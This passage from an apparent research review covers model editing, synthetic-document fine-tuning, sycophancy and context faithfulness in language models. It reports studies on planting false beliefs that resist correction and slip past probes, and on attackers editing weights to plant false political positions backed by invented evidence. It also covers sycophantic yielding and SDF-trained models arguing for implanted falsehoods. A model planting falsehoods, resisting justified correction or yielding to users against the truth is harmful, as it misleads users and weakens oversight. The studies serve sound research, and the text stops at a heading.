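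This is probably because an edit counts as complete once the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, and nothing raises its probability further. A system that shows only answers above a confidence threshold might therefore withhold a correct update. But because the inserted facts were false, low confidence in them is hardly a defect, and the study does not show that true edits would produce equally low confidence. The comparison with unedited models is also unreliable in places, because both Qwen models scored zero before editing, which suggests that the scoring did not recognise their answers.

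### Edits that ignore the word "not"

An edited model that has learned the new fact should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with nine locate-then-edit methods on four datasets. They also reversed the edit itself, inserting statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the edit target, here "English", after AlphaEdit:

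| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 |

On CounterFact, inserting the statement that her language is not English made the model name English 83% of the time.

This failure is unsurprising given how ROME and its successors work. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "Darrieux" cannot depend on the words that follow. The key at that word is therefore the same in "Darrieux is" and "Darrieux is not", and the edited matrix returns the same value. Only later processing can take "not" into account, and the edit does not train the model to do this.

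The figures Liu, Xu and colleagues report do not support their claim that every method collapsed on every dataset. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 answered between 4% and 8% of the negated questions with the edit target, depending on which of the nine methods was used. Edits also succeeded less often on that dataset, which the researchers interpret as a tension between forcing an answer and respecting its meaning. The main tables omit unedited models, and some of these answers may have nothing to do with the edit, since someone who knows that Darrieux spoke French might well continue "is not" with "English".

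Their true-or-false test avoids this problem. They asked Qwen2.5 7B whether the statement it had just learned to complete was true. After MEMIT, it completed 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts with the new answer but labeled only 37.3% of the resulting statements true. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the edited models mostly labeled their own new answers false. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern in their small artificial world.

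### Edits that later training removes

Developers often train a model further after editing it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the edits in 254 configurations. The training data covered common-sense reasoning and multi-step questions, and was unrelated to the edited facts.

In Llama 2, AlphaEdit's success rate on 1,000 ZsRE edits fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after training with a small adapter, and to 24.4% after training all the weights. The edits were much more stable in GPT-J, where the rate fell from 99.3% to 84.7% with an adapter and hardly fell with full training. After 100 edits in Llama 2, adapter training lowered MEMIT's success rate by 10 percentage points and AlphaEdit's by 35. A few figures in the paper's tables are repeated where they should differ, so small differences are best ignored, but the losses in Llama 2 are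 too large for this to matter.

Cheng and colleagues conjecture that AlphaEdit's protection is what makes its edits fragile. AlphaEdit writes edits into directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so training on ordinary text may do little to keep those directions unchanged.

When the researchers trained only the unedited layers, the success rate of 1,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 2 still fell from 100% to 60.3%. An edit works by producing a value that later layers turn into the desired word, so it can stop working if those layers change.

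When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model does not always return to its old answer. In one case, an edit had changed an employee's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Fine-tuning can also make a failed edit work. One edited model gave Darrieux's mother tongue as "United States", and after fine-tuning it gave the intended answer, "English", perhaps because fine-tuning had removed other edits that interfered.

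### Training on invented documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF, takes a different approach. It does not look for the place where the model keeps a fact. It trains the model on thousands of documents from a world in which the fact is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this procedure:

1. A language model writes several paragraphs describing that world, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
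2. It plans and writes many kinds of document that take the fact for granted, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, then criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the target model to predict the text, much as in its original training. Without the web pages and a tag that marks the invented documents, the model tends to bring up the fact in unrelated answers.

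The description in the first step specifies which other facts should change along with the edited one. Hase and colleagues found that ordinary editing requests leave this out. For example, if an edit makes gravity follow an inverse cube law, someone has to decide whether the length of a year also changes.

Slocum and colleagues inserted 24 false facts, one at a time, into the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with the most convincing of 20 system prompts. They defined "belief depth" as the extent to which an inserted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training, and measured it in three ways.

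**Generality.** One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, with no mention of the temperature in the prompts. After SDF or prompting, the model used the false fact in such tasks. After AlphaEdit, it mostly did not, but AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to split each story into single-sentence edits.

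**Robustness.** The researchers told the model that someone had trained it on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that contained the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted and AlphaEdit models often abandoned the false fact, while SDF models usually kept it. Some SDF models tried to persuade Claude with details from the invented world. Letting a Qwen3 model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

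**Internal representation.** After either SDF or prompting, a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the inserted fact as true and the original one as false. In a harder test, the researchers inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones, and tested each probe on a fact it had not seen.

How well SDF worked depended on the fact:

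| Kind of fact | Example (all are false) | Result with SDF |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held, and the specially trained probes missed all of them |
| Before the training data end | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held, and the probes missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held, but the probes detected them |
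| Plainly absurd | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny, and the probes detected them |

The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The success with recent events is less impressive than it looks, because many of the false versions denied surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad government, and the unedited model often already treated them as plausible. Detection by a probe also does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have responded to those words.

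Conflict with a great deal of other knowledge made a fact hard to insert. This fits the finding by Xu, Zhao and colleagues that models retain a fact better when they answer related questions well. The result is also encouraging for real updates. A new prime minister, like the false claim about Dustin Johnson, contradicts one stored answer and little else.

The robustness result is more troubling for anyone who wants a model to stay correctable. The inserted facts were false, so a model that held its position in the debates was rejecting a justified correction. A developer who used SDF to insert the name of this year's prime minister might find that the model resists correction just as strongly when the next election makes that name outdated.

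### Facts asserted only in the prompt

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compared SDF with the easiest alternative, stating the fact in the system prompt. An unmodified Qwen3 8B sometimes went along with the false fact but nearly always said it came from the prompt. In one test with 80 facts, the model acted on the fact in 30% of its answers and did so without mentioning the source in only 8%.

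They also decoded the model's internal signals into words while it processed an answer based on the false fact. Putting the fact in the prompt made words such as "false" and "incorrect" appear much more often. These words showed no such increase in a model trained on the fact with SDF. This seems to contradict the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose standard probes mostly classified prompted facts as true. The two studies used different models, prompts and measurement methods, so either result could be specific to its set-up. Both found that models abandon prompted facts more easily than trained ones when challenged.

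Sutradhar and Roger then trained a single model on invented documents about many facts, each with its fact stated in a tag at the start. They wanted the model to accept any fact placed in the tag, including facts it had never seen. On simple questions, it used a new fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. When the user pushed back, it still abandoned the new fact more often than an SDF model did, but it was better at telling real places and organisations from invented ones, an ability that ordinary SDF had damaged.

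This work tests how models behave when they hold a false belief, so an answer that cites the prompt counts as a failure. For someone updating a model with real news, the same answer would be a success because it uses the new fact and tells the user where it came from. For this use, shallow acceptance has advantages over a deep implant, after which the model presents the new fact as old knowledge.

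### Does factual alignment make later edits harder?

None of these studies edits the same model before and after factuality training, so they do not answer this directly. The closest evidence is in the results of Hasegawa and colleagues, who applied ROME to five base models and to the chat versions that developers had made from them. The table shows how often the new answer carried over to a paraphrase, in per cent:

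| Model | Wikidata facts, base | Wikidata facts, chat | ZsRE, base | ZsRE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 40.3 | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 59.0 | 91.7 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.0 | 64.2 | 87.9 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.3 | 65.2 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.9 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 60.4 |

In four of the five families, edits carried over less well after chat training. On the exact wording of the edit, the two versions of each of these four models scored within 2 points of each other. Later training may therefore make edits shallower without making them fail outright. But several of the gaps are small, the result is reversed for Mistral, and chat training changes much more than factual accuracy. A chat model may also continue an unfinished sentence differently.

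Accuracy methods that act while the model answers could help an edit in the weights. Contrastive decoding may work against a new fact in the prompt because both the strong and the weak model receive the prompt. If only the strong model's weights are edited, the weak model still gives the old answer a higher probability, so the contrast should push towards the new one. The same should hold for DoLa if the early layer it subtracts comes before the edited layer. This is a prediction from the formulas, and it would be easy to test by applying the same edits to one model, switching each accuracy method on and off, and asking paraphrased, negated and true-or-false questions about the new facts.

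## Revising on evidence without giving way to pressure

A model that changes its answer for anyone can be talked out of the truth. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, tested ten models on multiple-choice questions. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong option, and if it was wrong, the user suggested the right one. Five of the models show how widely the results varied (all figures are percentages):

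| Model | First answer right | Gave up a right answer | Accepted the right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 8.3 | 79.9 | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9 | 47.6 | 99.8 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.1 | 3.9 | 31.6 | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.1 | 49.9 | 35.8 | −14.1 |

SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, so it would get a perfect score on a test with only helpful suggestions. GPT-4o mini rarely gives up a right answer, but it also keeps most of its wrong ones.

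Nee and colleagues judge a change by whether the new answer is right. The users in their study gave no reasons, so a model could tell good suggestions from bad ones only by what it already knew. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for judging a change by the support available when the model makes it. The two standards differ when a model follows good evidence to a wrong answer or accepts an unsupported claim that happens to be true.

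### Defining the two kinds of change

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measure revising on evidence separately from giving way to pressure. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user appears to believe or want. In their test, a model gives a first answer ŷ₀ to a question x, whose correct answer is y*. The user then sends a second message, and the model gives a new answer ŷ₁.

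Unsupported yielding means giving up a right answer under disagreement that brings no evidence. Its rate is

R_UY = |{x : ŷ₀ = y* and ŷ₁(pressure) ≠ y*}| / |{x : ŷ₀ = y*}|

Warranted revision, which Ma and colleagues call rational updating, means correcting a wrong answer after receiving evidence:

R_RU = |{x : ŷ₀ ≠ y* and ŷ₁(evidence) = y*}| / |{x : ŷ₀ ≠ y*}|

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If it gives up 15 of those answers under pressure, R_UY is 25%. If it corrects 30 of the other 40 when given evidence, R_RU is 75%.

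The pressure message contains a wrong answer and the question "Are you sure?" The evidence message presents a true passage as a reference note. A third message presents the same passage as the user's opinion, beginning "I think". The questions come from four datasets: TruthfulQA; PopQA, which has questions about little-known people, places and works; EX-FEVER, which has claims to mark true or false; and AQuA, which has algebra problems, with worked solutions as the evidence.

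The table gives each model's rates before any training, averaged over the four datasets (in per cent):

| Model | First answer right | Unsupported yielding | Warranted revision, reference note | Warranted revision, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.6 | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.0 | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.9 | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

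The averages hide large differences between datasets. On TruthfulQA, the notes corrected only 7 to 17% of wrong answers, compared with 59 to 90% on the other three. The TruthfulQA notes are sentences from Wikipedia that often do not state the answer. For the question about the smallest country of at least one square mile, the note gives the areas of Nauru and Monaco, and the model must work out the answer.

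EX-FEVER offers only two answers, so a model that switches whenever it receives a second message would score 100% on both yielding and revision. Llama 3.1 came fairly close, at 91.2% and 79.9%. Some of its revisions may therefore be a response to being questioned rather than to the evidence. Sending the pressure message after wrong answers too would show how many.

### Training for one behaviour or both

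Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One set of pairs taught the model to keep a right answer under pressure, another taught it to correct a wrong answer when given evidence, and a joint set combined the two. The table shows how Llama 3.1's rates changed on new questions, in percentage points. Less yielding and more revision are both improvements.

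| Training | Dataset | Yielding | Revision, reference note | Revision, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withstand pressure | TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Withstand pressure | PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Withstand pressure | EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Withstand pressure | AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Joint | TruthfulQA | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| Joint | PopQA | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
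| Joint | EX-FEVER | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Joint | AQuA | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, training Llama 3.1 only to withstand pressure reduced how often it yielded by 32.9 points, but it also reduced how often the model revised its answer when revision was warranted by 48.9 to 53.7 points. This is the clearest trade-off in the study, although the revision rate is hardest to interpret on this dataset. The model also became much less likely to correct itself on AQuA, where it had five options and a worked solution, so the true-or-false format is not the only cause.

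Training only for revision could cause the opposite problem, making a model give way to pressure more often. On AQuA, this training raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 3.1 corrected when given a reference note by 15.0 points, but it also raised the rate of yielding by 11.7 points.

The trade-off did not always appear. On PopQA, training Llama 3.1 only to withstand pressure improved both behaviours and made its first answers 7.8 points more accurate. Joint training removed the large loss on EX-FEVER while keeping most of the reduction in yielding. A trade-off remained on one of the four datasets each for Llama 3.1 and Gemma, on two for Llama 3.2 and on three for Qwen3. In the other 9 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, yielding fell and both revision rates rose.

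Ma and colleagues count a result as a trade-off no matter how small the loss is. They include Llama 3.1's 3.0-point drop on TruthfulQA, although the test set has only 120 questions and the drop amounts to about two of them. The large losses on EX-FEVER and AQuA are much better evidence than the number of trade-offs.

Qwen3 is a different case, because training it to withstand pressure made it yield more on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Ma and colleagues count these as failed interventions rather than trade-offs. Joint training also increased yielding on three datasets and barely reduced it on the fourth. Ma and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is hard to improve because it already yields little and revises often before training, but its average revision rate was the lowest of the four models. A low starting rate of yielding also does not explain why training raised it.

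The training method seems to be part of the problem. When Qwen3 was trained to imitate the preferred answers from the same data, joint training reduced yielding and increased both kinds of revision on three of the four datasets. The gains were modest. On EX-FEVER, yielding fell by 8.9 points and revision rose by about 5.

### Do the two behaviours share a mechanism?

To see why one behaviour can drag down the other, Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that respond to pressure and to evidence. They measured the model's preference for the right answer over a chosen wrong one, y_w:

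m = log [ p(y*) / p(y_w) ]

They then estimated how much each neuron or attention head v contributes to the change in m when the user sends the message f:

Attr(v) = average of (v with f − v without f) × ∂m/∂v

The neurons and attention heads that contributed most to yielding to pressure overlapped heavily with those that contributed most to revising on evidence. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also in the top 50 for revision, as were 26 to 35 of the top 50 attention heads. Almost none would overlap by chance. Pressure and evidence also moved the hidden state in similar average directions, with cosines between 0.40 and 0.84 across models and datasets, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

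This could explain why suppressing one behaviour suppresses the other. However, both measures compare a conversation that has a second message with one that does not, so they may partly reflect the model reading a reply and choosing an answer again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found a cosine of 0.785 between two related directions, but withdrew the result after shuffling the labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9. Lee defined the directions differently, so this does not refute Ma and colleagues' finding, but it shows that a high cosine needs to be compared with results from shuffled data.

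Removing weights is a stronger test. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen2.5 7B, and set them to zero. They chose the weights without using examples of claims from reliable sources. The change reduced deference to users but also made the models less likely to accept corrections attributed to experts, reference works or tools. General abilities hardly changed. When they repeated the search using only claims from such sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same.

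Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in the behaviour of current models. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a trusted source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions would have corrected a wrong answer and half would have replaced a right one, so Sonnet 5 must also have accepted nearly all the false claims attributed to a trusted source. The deference does not seem to come from trying to please the user, because models deferred about as much when told that the user would never see the answer.

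### Separating pressure from evidence

If the two directions overlap, one remedy is to remove the shared part before steering. Ma and colleagues did this by subtracting from the yielding direction v_y its projection on the revision direction v_u:

v_y⊥ = v_y − proj(v_y onto v_u)

They treated v_u in the same way. On TruthfulQA, this raised the number of successful settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. A setting was successful if yielding did not increase and revision increased with both kinds of evidence message. In the best successful setting for Llama 3.1, yielding fell by 9.4 points, and revision rose by 4.5 points with one kind of message and 1.5 with the other. But a gain of 1.5 points corresponds to a single question, and Gemma's best result came without the separation.

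Adjusting the model's attention to specific parts of the prompt has worked better. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the model first quote the parts of a prompt that contain user pressure and those that contain relevant information. Their method, SPAE, then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information while it answers. When a user's claim and a document supported different answers, SPAE raised the share of Qwen3.5-9B's answers that followed the document from 44.0% to 58.2% and cut the share that followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%. The trade-off is therefore avoidable. But the document in this test was always false, so the result shows only that a model can favour documents over users, and whether it can tell which documents are reliable remains untested.

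Giving the model room to reason also helps. Lee asked multiple-choice questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whatever the answer, and varied how much the model could write before its final choice. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, c the rate of correction and k the rate of abandoning right answers, the challenge changes accuracy by

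Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

When a was 66%, the longer replies raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The user supplied no evidence, and the model found the reasons itself when asked to look again, so these are not warranted revisions in Ma and colleagues' sense.

Reasoning also seemed to separate correcting wrong answers from abandoning right ones inside the model. Lee trained a probe on hidden states to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The probe improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone when replies were short, but not when they were long. Lee also tested steering on Qwen3-4B without any written reasoning. Steering could stop the model from abandoning right answers, but it also stopped nearly all corrections. Some of the trade-offs in Ma and colleagues' study might therefore shrink if the models could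 reason at length.

Current models rarely give up simple facts under pressure. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with reasoning switched off, in conversations where users pushed a wrong answer for three turns. The models ended up accepting it in 1.3% of conversations about established facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting the user meant combining many clues. The rate on these puzzles was 35.5% when the models could not solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were retested with maximum reasoning, and neither accepted a wrong answer on any of these puzzles.

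This seems at odds with the 78% that Shapira and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 5. The questions probably explain much of the difference. Shapira and colleagues took theirs from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and deliberately included many that the model had first answered wrongly. A model that cannot check an answer has more reason to defer, but it is also easier to mislead.

### When someone withdraws the evidence

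Sometimes new information invalidates earlier evidence. For example, a newspaper might misquote Andy Burnham in an article naming him as prime minister and then retract the article. The retraction doesn't assert that he isn't prime minister, so a model that also has the official press release naming him should keep its answer. A model with no other support for the answer should reconsider it.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this on ten open models. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if there is none, the one with the highest score. Suppose candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. If the user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In other cases, the candidate who loses priority has a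 lower score than another candidate, so the answer should change.

The models had answered every question correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards, they were right in 93.1% of cases where the answer should change but in only 46.7% of cases where it should stay the same. Some of the written explanations suggest that this gap arose because the model treated a candidate who had lost priority as eliminated and compared only the others.

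Writing a short explanation first raised accuracy to 74.5% on answers that should stay the same. The models varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B kept 91.1% of the answers it should have kept, while Qwen3-14B kept 17.1%. On two sets of logic problems, the models again did worse when the answer should stay the same. On a task that involved tracking changing situations, they did slightly worse when the answer should change.

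Telling the models to review the remaining evidence improved their accuracy on unchanged answers by only 3.2 points on average. Fine-tuning on the candidate task raised it to about 99% or more for all five models that Park and colleagues trained. But the same training added only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the three other tasks, so the models may have learned the rules of the candidate task more than a general habit of checking what support remains.

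A benchmark that contains only cases where the answer should change would miss this failure. MQuAKE is one example, because each of its edits is meant to produce a new answer.

### What carries over to factual alignment

Training a model to keep its answers under pressure does not necessarily make those answers more accurate. In Ma and colleagues' study, such training changed the accuracy of first answers by between −8.5 and +7.8 points. Llama 3.1 became much harder to sway on EX-FEVER, but its first answers there became 7.1 points less accurate.

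The parallel is in what the training examples reward. If keeping the original answer is always right in training, nothing teaches the model to distinguish good evidence from mere disagreement. Factuality methods such as FLAME and KnowRL, which never reward a model for giving up a remembered answer, could have a similar effect, though it might well be weaker because they do not train the model to keep its answer when a second message challenges it. Running Ma and colleagues' test on models before and after such training would show whether the effect exists and how strong it is.

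*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026), a benchmark of how well models track users' opinions over many conversations, found that models which stayed close to the facts often missed legitimate changes in those opinions. This tension is closer to the one between accuracy and updating. But it is weak evidence on whether an accurate model resists new facts, because the beliefs that changed were the users' and the models date from 2024.

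Ma and colleagues' joint training is the more useful result for factual alignment because it shows that training on examples of both behaviours can often prevent the loss. The evidence they used in training was always true, though, so the training would also need some inaccurate documents.

### How easy updating helps manipulation

Making a model easier to correct also makes it easier for someone with bad intentions to plant a falsehood. An attacker can give the model a false document or, with access to the weights, edit them and distribute the altered copy. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the second route by trying to reverse what Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stated about the recorded positions of American public figures, such as whether Kamala Harris supports higher taxes on the wealthy. Their benchmark covers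 261 people and 2,178 positions.

An answer scored 0 if it did not give the false position, 1 if it gave the position without consistent evidence, and 2 if it also gave evidence that appeared to support it. ROME, the editing method that changes one matrix in the network, scored 0.99 on Llama and 1.30 on Mistral. Most of these edits were superficial. One edited Mistral model answered that Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, then described her work on a bill to ban assault weapons.

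A second round of editing made the falsehoods more convincing. Cao and colleagues had the edited model invent evidence for the false position, then edited that evidence into the model together with the position. This raised ROME's scores to 1.64 and 1.76, and the answers now included made-up interviews and websites.

The edits weakened when a user objected that the person's real position was well known. In a test of 200 cases, Llama's score fell from 1.71 to 0.65 after one objection and to 0.0 after a second. Mistral's fell from 1.84 to 1.09 and then 0.57. Such objections offer limited protection, because a user who doesn't know the truth has no reason to raise them. They also cited no specific evidence, so they may have worked only because of the same tendency that lets users talk a model out of true answers. An attacker could also use a more durable method, since the false facts that Slocum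 and colleagues inserted through thousands of invented documents usually survived several rounds of argument.

General tests would be unlikely to reveal the tampering, because the edited models did about as well as before on common-sense questions, mathematics and fact-checking. Questions about the person the edit was about would be more likely to reveal it. After the two-stage ROME edit, Llama's score for correctly stating that person's other positions fell from 1.73 to 0.29.

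## Methods that aim at both accuracy and updating

DeCK and Context-DPO make a model more likely to use a fact supplied to it. DeCK works while the model answers, and Context-DPO trains the model beforehand. Both considerably raise context-faithfulness in tests that use invented facts. Baolong Bi is first author of the papers on both methods and of the 2024 paper that reported the trade-off.

### DeCK: discounting the stored answer

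In *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024) call a stored answer stubborn if the model keeps it even when a new fact in the prompt contradicts it. The new answer's logit is often only slightly lower than the stored answer's. In one case, stating in the prompt that the official language of France is English raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1, but the logit of "French" was still higher, at 17.6.

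At each step, DeCK runs the same model on the prompt with the new fact and on the question alone. It then scores each token x:

score(x) = log p_with(x) − γ log p_without(x)

The number γ sets how much of the stored answer to subtract, and a value of 0.2 gave the best results. DeCK also raises the logits of words related to the new fact and applies the plausibility condition from contrastive decoding. It adds the chosen token to both texts before the next step.

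In the example, "French" led by 7.06 without the new fact and by 0.52 with it. Subtracting 0.2 × 7.06, or 1.41, puts "English" ahead by 0.89. If these were the only two answers, the probability of "English" would rise from 37% to 71%.

The contrastive methods for accuracy can penalise a new fact because both of the sources they compare receive it in the prompt. DeCK removes the fact from the text given to the source it subtracts. When the prompt contains no new fact, both sources receive the same text and each token's score is (1 − γ) log p. This flattens the probabilities without changing their order, so a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answers from memory as it would without DeCK.

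In terms of Bayes' theorem, DeCK with γ = 0.2 removes a fifth of the prior log odds and keeps all of the evidence. That may help an overconfident model, but it makes a calibrated one give its prior knowledge too little weight. If a calibrated model is 99% confident in its old answer and reads a document that favors a different answer by 20 to 1, its confidence should fall to 83%. DeCK would lower it to 66% with γ = 0.2 and to 33% with γ = 0.5, which would overturn the answer. Because DeCK subtracts the most where the model was most confident, it gives false documents the most added influence over the facts the model knows best.

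On MQuAKE's invented edits, DeCK raised the accuracy of in-context editing from 85.4% to 91.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 31.6% to 54.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On a harder subset, Llama 3 rose from 14.3% to 45.7%. When the system had to find the relevant edit among all the others, Llama 2 rose only from 20.7% to 22.4%. Accuracy also depended heavily on γ. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 84.6% with γ at 0.2 but 48.5% with γ at 0.5, which is below its 63.8% without DeCK.

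### Context-DPO: preferring the answer in the text

*Context-DPO* uses a dataset called ConFiQA, which contains passages about well-known subjects with one or more facts replaced. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and the President of the United States is Željko Komšić. The question is who is head of state of Moore's country. The preferred answer is Komšić, with reasoning based on the passage, and the rejected answer is Charles III, with reasoning based on the real facts. Ordinary DPO then trains the model to favour the preferred answer.

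On single-hop questions, this training raised the share of responses that gave the passage's answer from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 35.8% to 69.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2 7B. Training Qwen2 only to imitate the preferred answers had almost no effect (24.8%). Accuracy from memory changed little, with TruthfulQA MC1 scores shifting by −2.0 to +0.6 points across four models.

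Because the passages are false, these gains also mean that the models repeat falsehoods more often. No training pair rewards a model for rejecting a bad document. The scoring also counts a response as unfaithful if it mentions the original answer, so a model that gives the passage's answer and warns that it looks wrong gets no credit. This favours adopting the passage's answer without comment, the behaviour Luo and colleagues observed. Following the text strictly suits some tasks but is risky in a system that reads the open web.

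### Knowledgeable-R1: keeping sound memories

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses ConFiQA for the opposite purpose, counting the true answer as correct. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, trains a model with reinforcement learning to keep a correct stored answer when a document is wrong.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with this. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such training mostly reweights what a model already does, and a model that nearly always follows documents seldom produces its own answer for the training to reward. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore supplies those answers:

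1. The model answers each question several times without the document and several times with it.
2. Each answer earns a reward if it matches the correct one.
3. The training treats the answers from memory as if the model had given them with the document in the prompt, and compares them with the document-based answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation.
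4. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely. For answers from memory, the training multiplies negative advantages by a number between 0.01 and 1, so that they remain available even if documents usually work better.

Suppose a false document makes all four document-based answers wrong, while three of the four answers from memory are right. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the average reward is 0.375, and each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.3. Ordinary training would use only the four document-based answers, and the model would learn nothing from them because they all get the same reward.

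Half of the training documents were correct and half were false. The table shows the percentage of right answers for Qwen2.5 7B. "Memory" means the untrained model's answer without a document. The untrained figures in the last column are calculated from the published totals. The multi-hop passages contain several false facts when the document is wrong.

| Questions and training | Memory right, document wrong | Memory wrong, document right |
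|---|---|---|
| Single-hop, untrained | 28.5 | 65.2 |
| Single-hop, ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 72.0 |
| Single-hop, Knowledgeable-R1 | 66.0 | 73.1 |
| Multi-hop, untrained | 19.8 | 59.7 |
| Multi-hop, ordinary reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 72.2 |
| Multi-hop, Knowledgeable-R1 | 79.6 | 69.1 |

Knowledgeable-R1 improved the model on both tasks. On single-hop questions, which most resemble a plain report of a new fact, ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mixture did nearly as well. Much of the benefit on these questions seems to come from training on both good and bad documents, as in Ma and colleagues' joint training on pressure and evidence.

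The paper's abstract reports no degradation when documents are accurate, but some of its results show lower accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning in that case. On multi-hop questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.4% when the document contained one false fact, compared with 41.6% under ordinary reinforcement learning, but 73.8% when the document was right, compared with 78.1%. Developers can adjust this balance by changing the weight on document-based answers. In a test with Qwen2.5, doubling that weight raised accuracy with right documents from 75.5% to 78.0% and lowered it with wrong ones from 37.3% to 32.7%.

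The resistance also depends on the share of false documents in the training set. When half of the documents were false, Qwen2.5 correctly answered 43.9% of the multi-hop questions with one false fact despite a false document. This fell to 29.3% when a quarter were false and to 17.3% when 1% were, only 3 points above ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper interprets the 1% result as evidence of a genuine decision boundary, but the steep decline suggests that the model also learned how often to expect a false document, or needed many examples to learn to resist one.

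### FaithfulRAG: comparing individual facts

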